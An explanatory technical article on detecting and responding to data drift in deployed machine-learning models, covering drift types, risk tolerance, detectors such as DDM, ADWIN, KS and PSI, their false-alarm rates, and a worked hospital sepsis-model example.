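# Telling benign drift from dangerous drift in deployed AI systems

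## What drift is and when it is dangerous

A machine-learning model uses past cases to learn a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as a patient's vital signs into a risk score or a card payment into a fraud verdict. Once the model is in use, new cases eventually stop resembling the old ones, for example because instruments wear out or diseases mutate. Some AI systems also change, because developers update them or because they keep learning during use. Drift, or shift, is a change over time in the data a deployed system receives, in the relationship between its inputs and the correct outputs, or in the system's own behavior.

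Some drift needs no response, some calls for retraining the model on newer data, and some is bad enough that the model should stop working unsupervised. The overseer (the person, team or automated monitor that watches a deployed system and can change how it runs) has to tell these cases apart, often before anyone knows what the correct outputs were.

In the spring of 2020, many US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. At the University of Michigan,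 nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts. The study did not measure whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

### What can change

Write X for the inputs and Y for the correct output, which researchers also call the label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

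P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

The joint distribution of inputs X and correct outputs Y can be split into P(X) P(Y|X). P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y|X), which a predictive model tries to learn, is the probability that each output is correct for a given input. The joint distribution can also be split into P(Y) P(X|Y), where P(Y) is how common each correct output is and P(X|Y) is the mix of inputs for a given output.

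In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data. A given set of readings still indicates the same weather, but the model now receives different readings.

In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. During an outbreak, more patients have flu, but a patient with flu has the same symptoms as before.

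In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, when a new strain appears, symptoms that used to point to a mild illness now point to a serious one. Some papers, including *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), use the term only when P(X) stays fixed. The wider sense, in which P(X) may also change, is more useful to an overseer because in practice one seldom changes without the other.

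The three types overlap more than their definitions suggest. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) point out in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* that, by Bayes' rule, a change in any one of these distributions forces a change in at least one other. Suppose that fever with aching muscles is four times as common in people with flu as in people without it. If 10% of patients have flu, a patient with these symptoms has a 31% chance of having it. If the share rises to 30%, the chance rises to 63%. This is a pure label shift, yet it changes P(Y|X). Real drift can also combine these types. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) observe in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that a flu season changes how many people are ill, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change what the illness looks like.

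Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. Bayram and colleagues found "concept shift" used both for a change in P(Y|X) and for any sudden drift.

Data corruption is an important kind of change that fits the scheme badly. A broken sensor or faulty data feed alters the recorded inputs, so formally P(X) has changed, but the relation the model should learn has not. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) therefore treat adapting to such corruption as an error. They add that a detector that tracks only the error rate may be unable to tell corruption from concept shift.

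### When it changes

Drift can also be classified by its timing. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) distinguishes four patterns by how one source of data replaces another.

In sudden drift, a new source of data replaces the old one at a single moment, as when a pandemic or a new regulation changes what people buy. In gradual drift, both sources are active for a while and the new one supplies a growing share of the cases, as when customers switch one by one to a new way of paying. The first few of these cases are easy to mistake for noise. Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states, each so close to the last that the change is visible only over a long period, like the slow wear of a machine. In recurring drift, a state that the system has encountered before returns.

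Žliobaitė does not count random noise as drift, because the source of the data stays the same. She also excludes seasonal changes that come and go on known dates. But the summer peak in ice cream sales starts at a different time each year, depending on the weather, and she counts it as drift because of that uncertainty.

Any of these patterns can occur with any type of shift, and knowing the pattern is not enough to predict the harm. A hospital that opens a maternity ward changes its mix of patients overnight, but its model may lose no accuracy, while a sensor that loses a little precision every month can eventually make a model useless. How a change is classified also depends on the observation window, since a change that looks gradual over a week may look sudden over ten years. Measures of drift speed and size make the classification less arbitrary, but they don't measure the consequences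 either.

### Risk, tolerance and the grades of drift

To talk about consequences an overseer needs a loss, which is a number that scores each output against the correct one. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Risk is the expected loss on the data that the model currently meets:

R = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

where f is the model. With the simplest loss, risk is just the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare current risk with risk in a reference period of known, acceptable performance, and they let the overseer fix in advance a tolerance ε, the rise that is still acceptable. A shift is benign as long as

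R(now) ≤ R(reference) + ε

and harmful once R(now) is larger. A shift that lowers the risk is benign too, however dramatic it looks. Around this inequality they build a test that can run continuously as correct answers arrive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise treats a shift as harmful when it degrades performance excessively.

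Suppose a hospital's sepsis-alert model had a 10% error rate in the reference period, and its overseer accepts a rise of 5 percentage points. The highest acceptable error rate is then 15%. Allowing a 50% relative increase would set the same limit. But for a model with a 1% error rate, the 5-point tolerance would let errors grow sixfold, to 6%, while the 50% tolerance would set the limit at 1.5%.

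The choice of loss matters at least as much. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case among the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it. Eight extra errors per 100 patients exceed a 5-point tolerance, but nearly all are false alarms. A hospital that worries mostly about missed cases would look at the one extra miss among the 11 patients with sepsis, a loss of about 9 points, though that figure rests on a single patient in the scenario.

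An average can also hide harm to one group. If dialysis patients make up 5% of the hypothetical hospital's admissions and their error rate jumps from 10% to 60% while everyone else's stays at 10%, the overall error rate rises only to 12.5%, well within the tolerance. Drift therefore counts as benign only if risk stays within tolerance for every loss and every group the overseer has chosen to watch. Under this definition, drift that harms a group the overseer forgot to list can still count as benign.

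Podkopaev and Ramdas divide drift into benign and harmful. An overseer deciding how to respond also needs to distinguish dangerous drift from other harmful drift. Harmful drift is dangerous if routine retraining cannot repair it safely, or cannot repair it before unacceptable damage is done. Retraining is unsafe if the newest data are corrupt, and it may also be too slow. Under the default settings of Sadeghian and colleagues, it takes roughly 6,400 cases from the onset of drift to wait for correct answers, collect enough of them, retrain the model and try out the new version. At 100 patients a day, that is about two months. Whether drift is dangerous therefore depends on where the system is used as well as on the data. The same rise in errors might be harmful but not dangerous in a film recommender, yet dangerous in an intensive-care unit.

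### Why size and harm differ

Podkopaev and Ramdas open their paper with two simulated shifts that show why we can't judge how dangerous drift is by how far the data have moved.

In the first, each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The correct output depends, apart from a little noise, on whether the point lies inside a quarter circle of radius one half around one corner. The reference points are spread evenly over the square, and the later points crowd toward that corner. This is a big change: the share of points inside the quarter circle goes from about 20% to about 48%. Yet the boundary has not moved, so a model that has learned it well goes on working. (Its error rate need not stay exactly constant, since more points now fall near the boundary, where the noise matters.)

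The second is a label shift. Two classes form round clouds, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centers are 4 units apart. The share of class 1 falls from 70% to 30%. The best classifier for the reference data misclassifies about 1.3% of class 1 and 3.7% of class 0. The shift doesn't change either rate, but class 0 now makes up more of the data, so overall error rises from about 2% to about 3%.

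Later in the paper, Podkopaev and Ramdas move the centers to 2 units apart, so that the clouds largely overlap. The best classifier then gets about 7.7% of class 1 and 28.2% of class 0 wrong. The same fall from 70% to 30% raises the error rate from about 14% to about 22%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the shift is benign in the first version and harmful in the second, although the class shares changed by the same amount. The direction also matters, since a shift toward the class the model handles better lowers the error rate.

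Human intuition is no more reliable than distance as a guide to which drift is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas also trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. The only distortion that consistently harmed the network's performance was moving the digit within the frame, which looks like the mildest one to a person.

The effects of shift vary just as widely outside simulated data. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, examined 14 shifts in models that classify the rows of a table. The effects ranged from a gain of 9.4 points in accuracy to a loss of 83.5, and half of the shifts stayed within the 4.8 points that they treated as benign. In a further experiment, they created a pure concept shift by permuting the correct answers and leaving the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points on ten datasets,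 and on nine of them a monitor that uses only the inputs did no better than it had with no shift. When they changed the class proportions instead, accuracy barely changed, but the monitor detected the shift strongly on seven of the ten datasets. Permuting every answer is an extreme intervention, and a real concept shift will often leave some trace in the inputs, though it is not guaranteed to.

### The four responses

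An overseer who suspects drift can leave the model alone, retrain it, fall back to something safer, or call for human review.

Leaving the model alone takes no immediate effort, and the overseer can reverse that decision the next day. But nobody can undo the errors the model makes in the meantime, such as missing a case of sepsis.

Retraining usually costs more than other responses to drift. In a study of loan data, *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) assign a cost of 5 units to retraining, which covers computing, validation and governance, 1 unit to recalibration and 0 to doing nothing. Recalibration corrects the model's stated probabilities without changing how it ranks cases. They argue that moderate drift may distort only the probabilities, in which case a full retrain is wasted. Retraining is easy to undo if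 the old version is still available, but otherwise a bad retrain can be worse than the drift. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore keep the old version ready while the new one handles a fifth of the cases on trial.

Fallback means using a safer mode in place of the model: an earlier version, a simple rule, or no automated output, as at Michigan. Sadeghian and colleagues rate the work of returning to the previous version at 20% of a retrain, because it takes some deployment work but no training. That figure leaves out the benefits lost while the model is off. A ward without alerts, for example, may miss patients whom the model would have caught. Fallback is quick to reverse, and *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) puts it first for safety. When risk may have crossed the limit, the controller withholds predictions or hands cases over, and only then schedules a rollback or a retrain. However,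 an earlier version is a poor fallback if the world has changed, because it learned from even older data.

In human review, a person examines the alarm or the affected decisions before the system continues unchanged. Sadeghian and colleagues set the cost of an alert at 5% of the cost of a retrain, mostly for the reviewer's time. Review doesn't commit the overseer to any action, but in their scheme the current model keeps serving in the meantime, and the 5% leaves out the harm from a slow review of dangerous drift. All these costs are the researchers' assumptions, not measurements, and a hospital would have to substitute its own.

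The responses can also be combined. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a governance system for medical AI that decides whether to release a retrained model and separately raises an alarm if the model in use is at risk. When given badly corrupted sepsis data, the system rejected the retrained model and raised an alarm about the model in use. Neither retraining nor making no change was then acceptable, so the remaining options were using a fallback and involving people.

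### Four changes at one hospital

Return to the invented hospital, with its 10% error rate and its 5-point tolerance. Over one year its sepsis-alert model meets four changes.

A new housing district opens nearby, and the hospital starts to admit many more young patients. Some months later, the laboratory changes its software, and the feed starts reporting lactate, a blood measurement doctors use to assess sepsis, in milligrams per deciliter instead of millimoles per liter, so every reading is suddenly about nine times as large. In winter, flu season arrives a few weeks earlier than the year before and fills the wards with feverish patients. Toward the end of the season, a new strain starts to spread that is mild in most adults but severe in children.

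For each change, should the overseer leave the model alone, retrain it, switch to a fallback, or call in a clinician? How much of the answer could the overseer know in the first week, when the inputs have already changed but few diagnoses are available?

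## How drift detectors work and how often they give false alarms

Some drift detectors track the model's errors, and others compare new inputs with data from the reference period. In the first week after a change, a hospital has plenty of new inputs but few diagnoses, so detectors that compare inputs can start at once, while those that track errors can't work until more diagnoses arrive.

A false alarm is one that goes off when the condition the detector tests for is absent. If a detector that watches inputs goes off because a new housing district sends the hospital younger patients, the alarm is correct, even if the model handles those patients well. Bayram and colleagues would call it false, since performance has not suffered. These two kinds of false alarm have different remedies. A stricter threshold gets rid of alarms caused by chance, but a detector that tests only inputs can't measure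 harm at any threshold.

### Detectors that watch errors

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which later studies still use as a baseline. It keeps a running error rate. After i cases, let p be the share that the model got wrong. If the true error rate is steady, p varies around it by chance, with a standard deviation of about

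s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

DDM remembers the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was at its lowest, p_min and s_min. It then compares every new p + s with two levels:

- warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 s_min
- drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

The invented hospital's sepsis model has a 10% error rate. After 1,000 patients and 100 errors, p is 10% and s is 0.95 percentage points. If their sum is the lowest so far, the warning level is 11.9% and the drift level is 12.85%. Suppose the model's error rate then doubles to 20%, with the errors evenly spaced. After another 106 patients, p is 10.96% and s is 0.94 points, so their sum reaches 11.9% and DDM gives a warning. After 239 patients at the higher error rate, p is 11.93%, the sum passes 12.85%, and DDM signals drift. At 100 patients a day, this takes about two and a half days if every diagnosis is available immediately.

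DDM then trains a new model on the cases that have come in since the warning. In this example, those are about 130 patients, which is a small training set for a sepsis model. If the error rate falls again after a warning without reaching the drift level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the existing model.

Because p averages over every case since the start, a long stable history slows the detector down. If the hospital had seen 10,000 patients before the change instead of 1,000, DDM would take about 640 patients to reach the drift level after the same doubling. DDM can also give false alarms early in the record. A model with a 10% error rate has about a 4% chance of getting its first 30 cases right. If it does, p_min and s_min are both zero, and a single mistake is enough to reach the drift level. Software usually reduces this risk by making DDM wait for a minimum number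 of cases.

Gama and colleagues mainly tested whether DDM helps a model recover from drift. On one simulated stream in which the correct answers suddenly reverse, a decision tree ended with an error rate of 49% without DDM and 8% with it. A simpler model, the perceptron, gained little from DDM on most streams and did slightly worse on some. To check for false alarms, they used Adult, a set of census records from a single point in time, where the pattern to be learned should be stable. DDM never declared drift there when used with a decision tree, which is encouraging but covers only one dataset and one type of model.

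ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, drops the long memory. It keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output. After each new result it looks for a place to cut the window into an older and a newer part whose error rates differ by more than a threshold ε. When it finds one, it signals drift and throws the older part away. The window therefore grows while nothing happens and shrinks after a change, and the overseer doesn't have to choose its length. Khan and Sadaoui give the threshold as

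ε = √( (1 / 2m) · ln(4|W| / δ) )

where |W| is the length of the whole window and δ is the false-alarm probability that the overseer accepts. They call m the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts. The Hoeffding bound behind the formula (a limit on how far an average can stray by chance) in fact calls for half of that, m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁), for parts of n₀ and n₁ results. The |W| inside the logarithm pays for the many places where ADWIN could cut.

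With two parts of 500 results each and δ = 0.002, m is 250 and ε is 0.17. The error rate would have to rise by 17 points for ADWIN to report drift at this cut, so it would miss the hospital's jump from 10% to 20%. With 2,000 results in each part, ε falls to 0.089 and ADWIN would detect the same jump. Requiring such large differences in small samples reduces false alarms but delays detection.

In this form, ADWIN applies its threshold to the difference in either direction, so it also responds when the model gets better. For both detectors, the stated confidence applies to a single comparison. Gama and colleagues describe DDM's drift level as 99% confidence, but DDM makes a new comparison after every case, and each comparison can produce a false alarm.

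### Detectors that watch inputs

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test checks one numerical input at a time, such as age. For every age, it computes the share of reference patients and the share of current patients who are younger. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the version that Khan and Sadaoui describe, with two windows of n values each, the test raises an alarm when this gap exceeds √(−ln α / n), where α is the accepted rate of false alarms. At α = 5%, the gap must exceed 17 percentage points with 100 patients in each window, but only 1.7 points with 10,000. A busy hospital will therefore get alarms about shifts that are real but too small to matter.

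Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to monitor credit scores. It sorts the values of an input into bins and compares the share in each bin in the reference data, p, with the current share, q:

PSI = Σ (p − q)(ln p − ln q)

Suppose the hospital sorts its reference patients by age into ten bins of 10% each. If the youngest group doubles to 20% and the others shrink evenly, PSI is 0.08. If it triples to 30%, PSI is 0.27. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) sets out the customary reading, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. Many monitoring systems use a single alarm threshold of 0.2. If a bin is empty in one of the two samples, the logarithm makes PSI infinite.

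KS and PSI usually test each input separately, so they can miss changes in the relationships between inputs. For example, if high lactate used to go with low blood pressure and no longer does, neither test will detect the change as long as each measurement's own distribution stays the same.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It needs a kernel, a function k that gives a high number for two similar records and a low number for two different ones, and it computes

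MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the two sets come from the same source, a new record resembles an old one as much as the old ones resemble each other, and the result is near zero. To set the alarm threshold, the software repeatedly shuffles the old and new records together, splits them at random and recomputes the value. It raises an alarm if the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. The result also depends on how the kernel measures similarity. An input with a huge numerical range can outweigh the other inputs.

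A fourth approach is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If nothing has changed, it does no better than chance. Its success is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen new record as more likely to be new than a randomly chosen old one, so 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. Khan and Sadaoui describe one such detector, D3, which raises an alarm when the AUC reaches a threshold set between those values. They note that it can detect only linear patterns of drift. A more flexible classifier can find subtler changes, but it must be scored on records it has not trained on, or it will appear to find differences in noise.

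### Why many tests give many false alarms

Suppose the hospital runs a KS test on each of 14 inputs every day at the 5% level, so each test gives a false alarm on one drift-free day in twenty. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on such a day is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, which makes about 15 days in a drift-free 30-day month. Real inputs such as pulse and temperature tend to move together, which lowers the figure somewhat.

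The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 14 tests then runs at 0.36%, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. With 100 patients in each window, the gap that sets off the KS test above rises from 17 points to 24. The 5% limit applies only to a single day, so over 30 independent days the chance of at least one false alarm is still about 78%. A later section describes tests that stay valid however often the overseer checks the results.

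A fixed PSI threshold has a different problem, because it comes with no false-alarm rate at all. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the distribution that PSI follows when nothing has changed. For B bins, n current records and m reference records, it is approximately

PSI ~ χ²(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

A chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom has an average of B − 1. With 10 bins, 50 current records and a reference set of 30,000, the average PSI is therefore 9 × (1/50 + 1/30,000), or 0.18. Chance alone brings the index almost to the usual threshold of 0.2, because 50 records spread over 10 bins average five per bin, and a bin that should hold five will often hold three or eight. By this formula, a single input passes 0.2 on 35% of drift-free days. With 14 independent inputs, at least one passes it on 99.8% of drift-free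 days.

The formula is an approximation. Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked it with 10,000 simulated pairs of samples, each with 500 records and 10 bins. The average PSI was 0.0183, compared with 0.0180 from the formula. They ask for at least five expected records in every bin and recommend at least 400 records in the smaller sample, so the formula is barely reliable for a batch of 50.

With 5,000 records a day, the average drops to about 0.002, so changes far larger than chance would produce can stay below a threshold of 0.2. That threshold can be sensible if the overseer only wants alerts about large shifts. But a score above 0.2 is stronger evidence of real change in a large hospital than in a small clinic.

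### A month with no drift

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often detectors give false alarms in practice. The experiment used the Adult census data on which Gama and colleagues had tested DDM, this time with about 30,000 records and 14 inputs. Every day for 30 days, Singh drew a random batch from the reference data, so there was no drift, and ran five detectors on it. They were PSI, with 10 bins and a threshold of 0.2; KS and MMD, both at the 5% level; LSDD, a relative of MMD; and a logistic regression classifier, with an alarm at an AUC of 0.6. Singh repeated the experiment with five random seeds and batch sizes from 50 to 500.

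The table shows the average number of days out of 30 with an alarm. The second column shows the number predicted for PSI by the chi-square formula if the 14 inputs are independent and any one of them can raise the alarm.

| Records per day | PSI, predicted | PSI, Singh | KS, Singh | MMD, Singh | Classifier, Singh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
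| 150 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | under 0.01 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

At 50 records PSI raised an alarm every day, as the formula predicts. At 100 to 200 records it raised far more alarms than predicted, and from 300 records upward it raised none. Uneven inputs are a likely cause of the extra alarms. Several columns in the Adult data are categorical, and some categories are rare, so many bins probably held far fewer records than a tenth of the batch. At 150 records, an overseer with similar data would do better to resample the reference data and count the alarms, as Singh did, than to rely on the formula's low predicted alarm rate.

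The KS figures are harder to explain. If a significant result at the 5% level on any of the 14 inputs counted as an alarm, KS should have raised one on about 15 days, but Singh reports fewer than one. Correlation between the inputs is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Singh doesn't state how the 14 results were combined into one daily alarm, and the "standard" runs may already have included some correction.

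That suspicion bears on one of the paper's main claims, that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms but also reduced sensitivity. In Singh's tables, the corrected and uncorrected rows are identical for KS, MMD and LSDD at every batch size. The table of detection rates has no corrected rows, so there are no figures to support the claimed loss of sensitivity either. The paper also gives the corrected significance level as about 0.007, but 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. The correction is mathematically sound, but this experiment is not evidence of how well it works.

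Singh then shifted one input, age, gradually over ten days. With a final shift of 5 years, KS raised an alarm on 30% of the drift days and PSI on 40%. With a final shift of 20 years, those figures rose to 90% and 84%. The classifier missed the shifts of 5 and 10 years and caught the 20-year shift on 46% of days. MMD never raised an alarm at any size of shift, so its month without false alarms is weak evidence that it works well. Singh did not check whether any of these shifts made a model's predictions worse.

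### What the benchmarks measure

*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to compare error-based detectors and detectors that compare input distributions on the same data. It paired five error-based detectors with five kinds of classifier. On three simulated streams with a sudden drift, the error-based detector ADWIN found every drift in the first affected batch and gave no false alarms, while DDM, also error-based, found none of the drifts. The input-based detectors that found every drift wrongly flagged between 10% and 41% of the drift-free batches. When the drift was spread over 10,000 records or more, the false-alarm rate of the error-based detectors rose as high as 100%.

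Those percentages are imprecise because each simulated stream had only two drift-free batches. A real dataset of flight delays, where the drift began on a Friday, also had only two, a Wednesday and a Thursday. The best result there, ADWIN's false-alarm rate of 50%, means one wrong alarm in two days. A more reliable finding is that the input-based detectors found no drift at all unless the researchers first rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1. Singh lists no such step, and its absence may explain why MMD missed a 20-year shift in age.

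Two benchmarks from 2026 use much longer drift-free stretches. In the first, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled the records within each of seven real data streams to remove any existing drift. They then inserted one drift at a random point in the second half of the stream, and repeated this 50 times for every stream and type of drift. They counted an alarm as correct if it came after the drift began and before a cutoff, which was set at 500 to 2,500 records after the drift was complete, depending on the stream. They tested 14 detectors. For each test stream, they tuned the detectors on the other six.

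Most alarms were false. With gradual drift, 4% to 8% of DDM's alarms were correct, depending on the type of drift, and 3% to 10% of ADWIN's. DDM caught 69% to 89% of the drifts, while ADWIN caught 10% to 34%. Another detector, GMA, caught practically all of them by raising alarms constantly. SEED and STEPD, which also compare recent errors with older ones, performed most consistently, but only 11% to 33% of STEPD's alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms depends on how rare drift is, and each stream contained one drift in thousands of records.

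The benchmark also shows which changes each family of detectors misses. One detector, ABCD(X), monitors only the inputs. When Cerqueira and colleagues suddenly scrambled the order of the inputs, it scored 0.98, almost perfect on a scale that combines missed drifts and false alarms. When they relabeled one class as another, it scored zero because the inputs hadn't changed. But it also scored only 0.02 when they removed every record in which a chosen input was above its median, even though this changes the inputs. That result is an exception to the paper's general statement that input-based detectors do better on changes to the inputs.

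The benchmark counts every inserted change as something to detect, whether or not the model's error rate went up. A model may still perform well after half the range of one input has disappeared. If an error-based detector then raises no alarm, the benchmark records a miss, even though an overseer who cares about harm would want no alarm.

In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) come closer to what an overseer needs, arguing that only a rise in error calls for action, so a detector should ignore improvements. They also separate false alarms from repeated alarms about a drift the detector has already found, which other studies often lump together. They ran ten error-based detectors with default settings on 16 datasets, all monitoring the same kind of simple model in nine configurations.

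No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most drifts and was among the fastest, but it was also among the more prone to false alarms. DDM and another older method, Page-Hinkley, gave few false alarms but reacted slowly. SEED, which did very well in the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, was more prone to false alarms here.

A smaller experiment by Iovine and colleagues may explain the disagreement about DDM. They ran DDM with three models on one simulated stream with gradual drift. The average distance between false alarms was 238,456 records with a naive Bayes model and 1,408 with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. At 100 patients a day, that would mean one false alarm every six and a half years with naive Bayes and one every two weeks with the Hoeffding tree. However, with naive Bayes, DDM also missed 70% of the drifts. Cerqueira and colleagues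 used a Hoeffding tree in their main experiments. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on both the detector and the model, so an overseer can't simply copy it from a published ranking.

In both benchmarks, the detectors receive each correct answer right after the prediction, which few hospitals could arrange. Cerqueira and colleagues also point out that shuffling removes the order in which real data arrive. Patients come in clusters, with more injuries at weekends and more infections in winter. Most of the tests above treat cases as independent, so these clusters would probably cause more false alarms than occurred in the benchmark.

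### What an alarm establishes about harm

An alarm from DDM is evidence that the model now makes more errors than it used to on cases with known answers. A rise in errors is much more direct evidence of harm than a change in inputs, and Bayram and colleagues name this as the main advantage of this family of detectors. But DDM tests only whether the rise is larger than chance would explain, so the overseer still needs to check whether it exceeds the tolerance.

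Suppose the hospital has seen 10,000 patients at a 10% error rate, and the rate then rises to 12% for every kind of patient. This drift is benign because the hospital tolerates 15%, but DDM still signals drift after about 4,800 more patients. Now suppose the new strain arrives and the error rate for children, who are 5% of admissions, rises as it did for dialysis patients in the earlier example. The overall rate rises only to 12.5%, and DDM signals drift after about 3,400 patients. The two alarms look nearly the same, and the second comes more than a month after the strain arrives. Running DDM separately on children would show the difference much sooner, but it would require more tests and so produce more false alarms. The hospital also can't tell from the alarm whether the extra errors are missed cases or needless alerts, or whether the cause is a new disease or a broken data feed.

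An alarm from a detector that monitors inputs is evidence that the current patients or their recorded measurements differ from the reference data, provided the detector's threshold suits the batch size. KS and PSI also show which input changed. When the laboratory switches its lactate units, all four methods should react within a day, if MMD's kernel gives lactate enough weight. They could react just as quickly to the new housing district, where the tripling of the youngest age group counts as a substantial change by the PSI bands. The unit switch may ruin the model's predictions, while the new district may not affect them. The new strain, which changes what the same symptoms mean in a child, may trigger no alarm.

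## What sudden, gradual and recurring drift say about the right response

How a change unfolds before and after an alarm may help the overseer choose a response. Researchers who study data streams have developed separate methods for adapting a model to sudden, gradual and recurring drift. These methods work best when the overseer has identified the type of drift correctly, which is harder than the names make it sound.

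### Measuring how a change unfolds

Because words such as "gradual" are vague, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, proposed numerical measures. All of them start from a distance D between the distributions of the data at two times. For drift that starts at time t and ends at time u, they are:

- magnitude: D(t, u), the distance between the start and the end
- duration: u − t
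- path length: the sum of the distances between successive moments from t to u, as the steps become very short
- average rate: path length divided by duration

They leave the choice of D open. One common choice is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no input is the difference between the two shares. Suppose 20% of the hospital's patients usually have a fever. The table shows four ways that share could change.

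| Share of patients with fever | Magnitude | Duration | Path length | Average rate per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps from 20% to 40% in a day | 20 points | 1 day | 20 points | 140 points |
| Climbs steadily from 20% to 40% | 20 points | 10 weeks | 20 points | 2 points |
| Climbs to 40%, falls back to 20%, climbs to 40% again | 20 points | 10 weeks | 60 points | 6 points |
| Climbs to 40% and falls back to 20% | 0 points | 10 weeks | 40 points | 4 points |

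The second and third changes have the same start, end and duration and differ only in path length. For the change in the last row, comparing the first week with the last would show no difference.

These measures are easier to define than to estimate, as Webb and colleagues acknowledge. If the hospital admits 700 patients a week and the true share of fevers stays at 20%, the measured share still changes by an average of 1.7 points from one week to the next by chance. Over ten weeks, these changes add up to a path length of 17 points, nearly as much as the steady climb in the table. When distance is measured over many inputs, small differences also accumulate until the magnitude is close to its maximum for almost any two periods, as Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017) show in *Understanding Concept Drift*.

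The length of the periods being compared matters too. In a set of flight records, Webb and colleagues found large changes from Friday to Saturday and from Saturday to Sunday, but hardly any between the first two whole weeks, because the daily swings were part of a stable weekly cycle. The difference between whole weeks rose sharply in the weeks that followed. A hospital with a similar weekly cycle would avoid alarms every weekend by comparing whole weeks instead of single days.

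### Resets, windows and ensembles

After a sudden and complete change, old cases only mislead the model, so the usual response is a reset, which discards the model and trains a new one on cases from after the change, as DDM does. Webb and colleagues suggest restarting after a sudden drift of large magnitude and refining the existing model after a small one. That advice makes sense if magnitude measures change in the link between inputs and correct outputs. If it measures change only in the inputs, the new housing district could produce a large magnitude, and a reset would discard a model that still works.

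A reset also depends on how clearly the detector registers the change. In simulations, Webb and colleagues suddenly changed the correct output for some or all input combinations. With EDDM, a variant of DDM, the model recovered much faster when every combination changed than when half or three quarters did. They did not investigate why, but a partial change may give the detector a weaker signal.

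Incremental drift has no single moment at which to reset the model, so the usual method is to train it only on a sliding window of the most recent cases. Khan and Sadaoui write that short windows suit sudden drift but may miss gradual change, while long windows can improve accuracy but may miss rapid drift. With a window of 3,000 patients, the hospital would need 30 days after a sudden change to drop the last old case. A window of 300 would need only three days, but if 11 in 100 patients have sepsis, it would hold just 33 sepsis cases. A softer version, called forgetting, gives each case less weight as it ages. If the weight shrinks by 2% a day, a case counts half as much after 34 days. With both methods, the model also loses what it learned about rare conditions that haven't occurred lately.

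One compromise is to keep two models. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes paired learners, in which a stable model trains on all past data and a reactive model trains only on a recent batch. If the reactive model starts to do better despite its smaller training set, the older data have probably become misleading.

During gradual drift, neither an old model nor a new one fits all the cases. A weighted ensemble combines the predictions of several models and gives more weight to those that have recently been accurate. As the new source takes over, the weights shift without anyone having to decide when the change happened. This takes more computing than running a single model, and the weights lag behind a sudden change. Žliobaitė adds that weights based on past accuracy suit sudden and incremental drift. For gradual and recurring drift,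 she points to methods that set the weights by testing the models on selected past cases.

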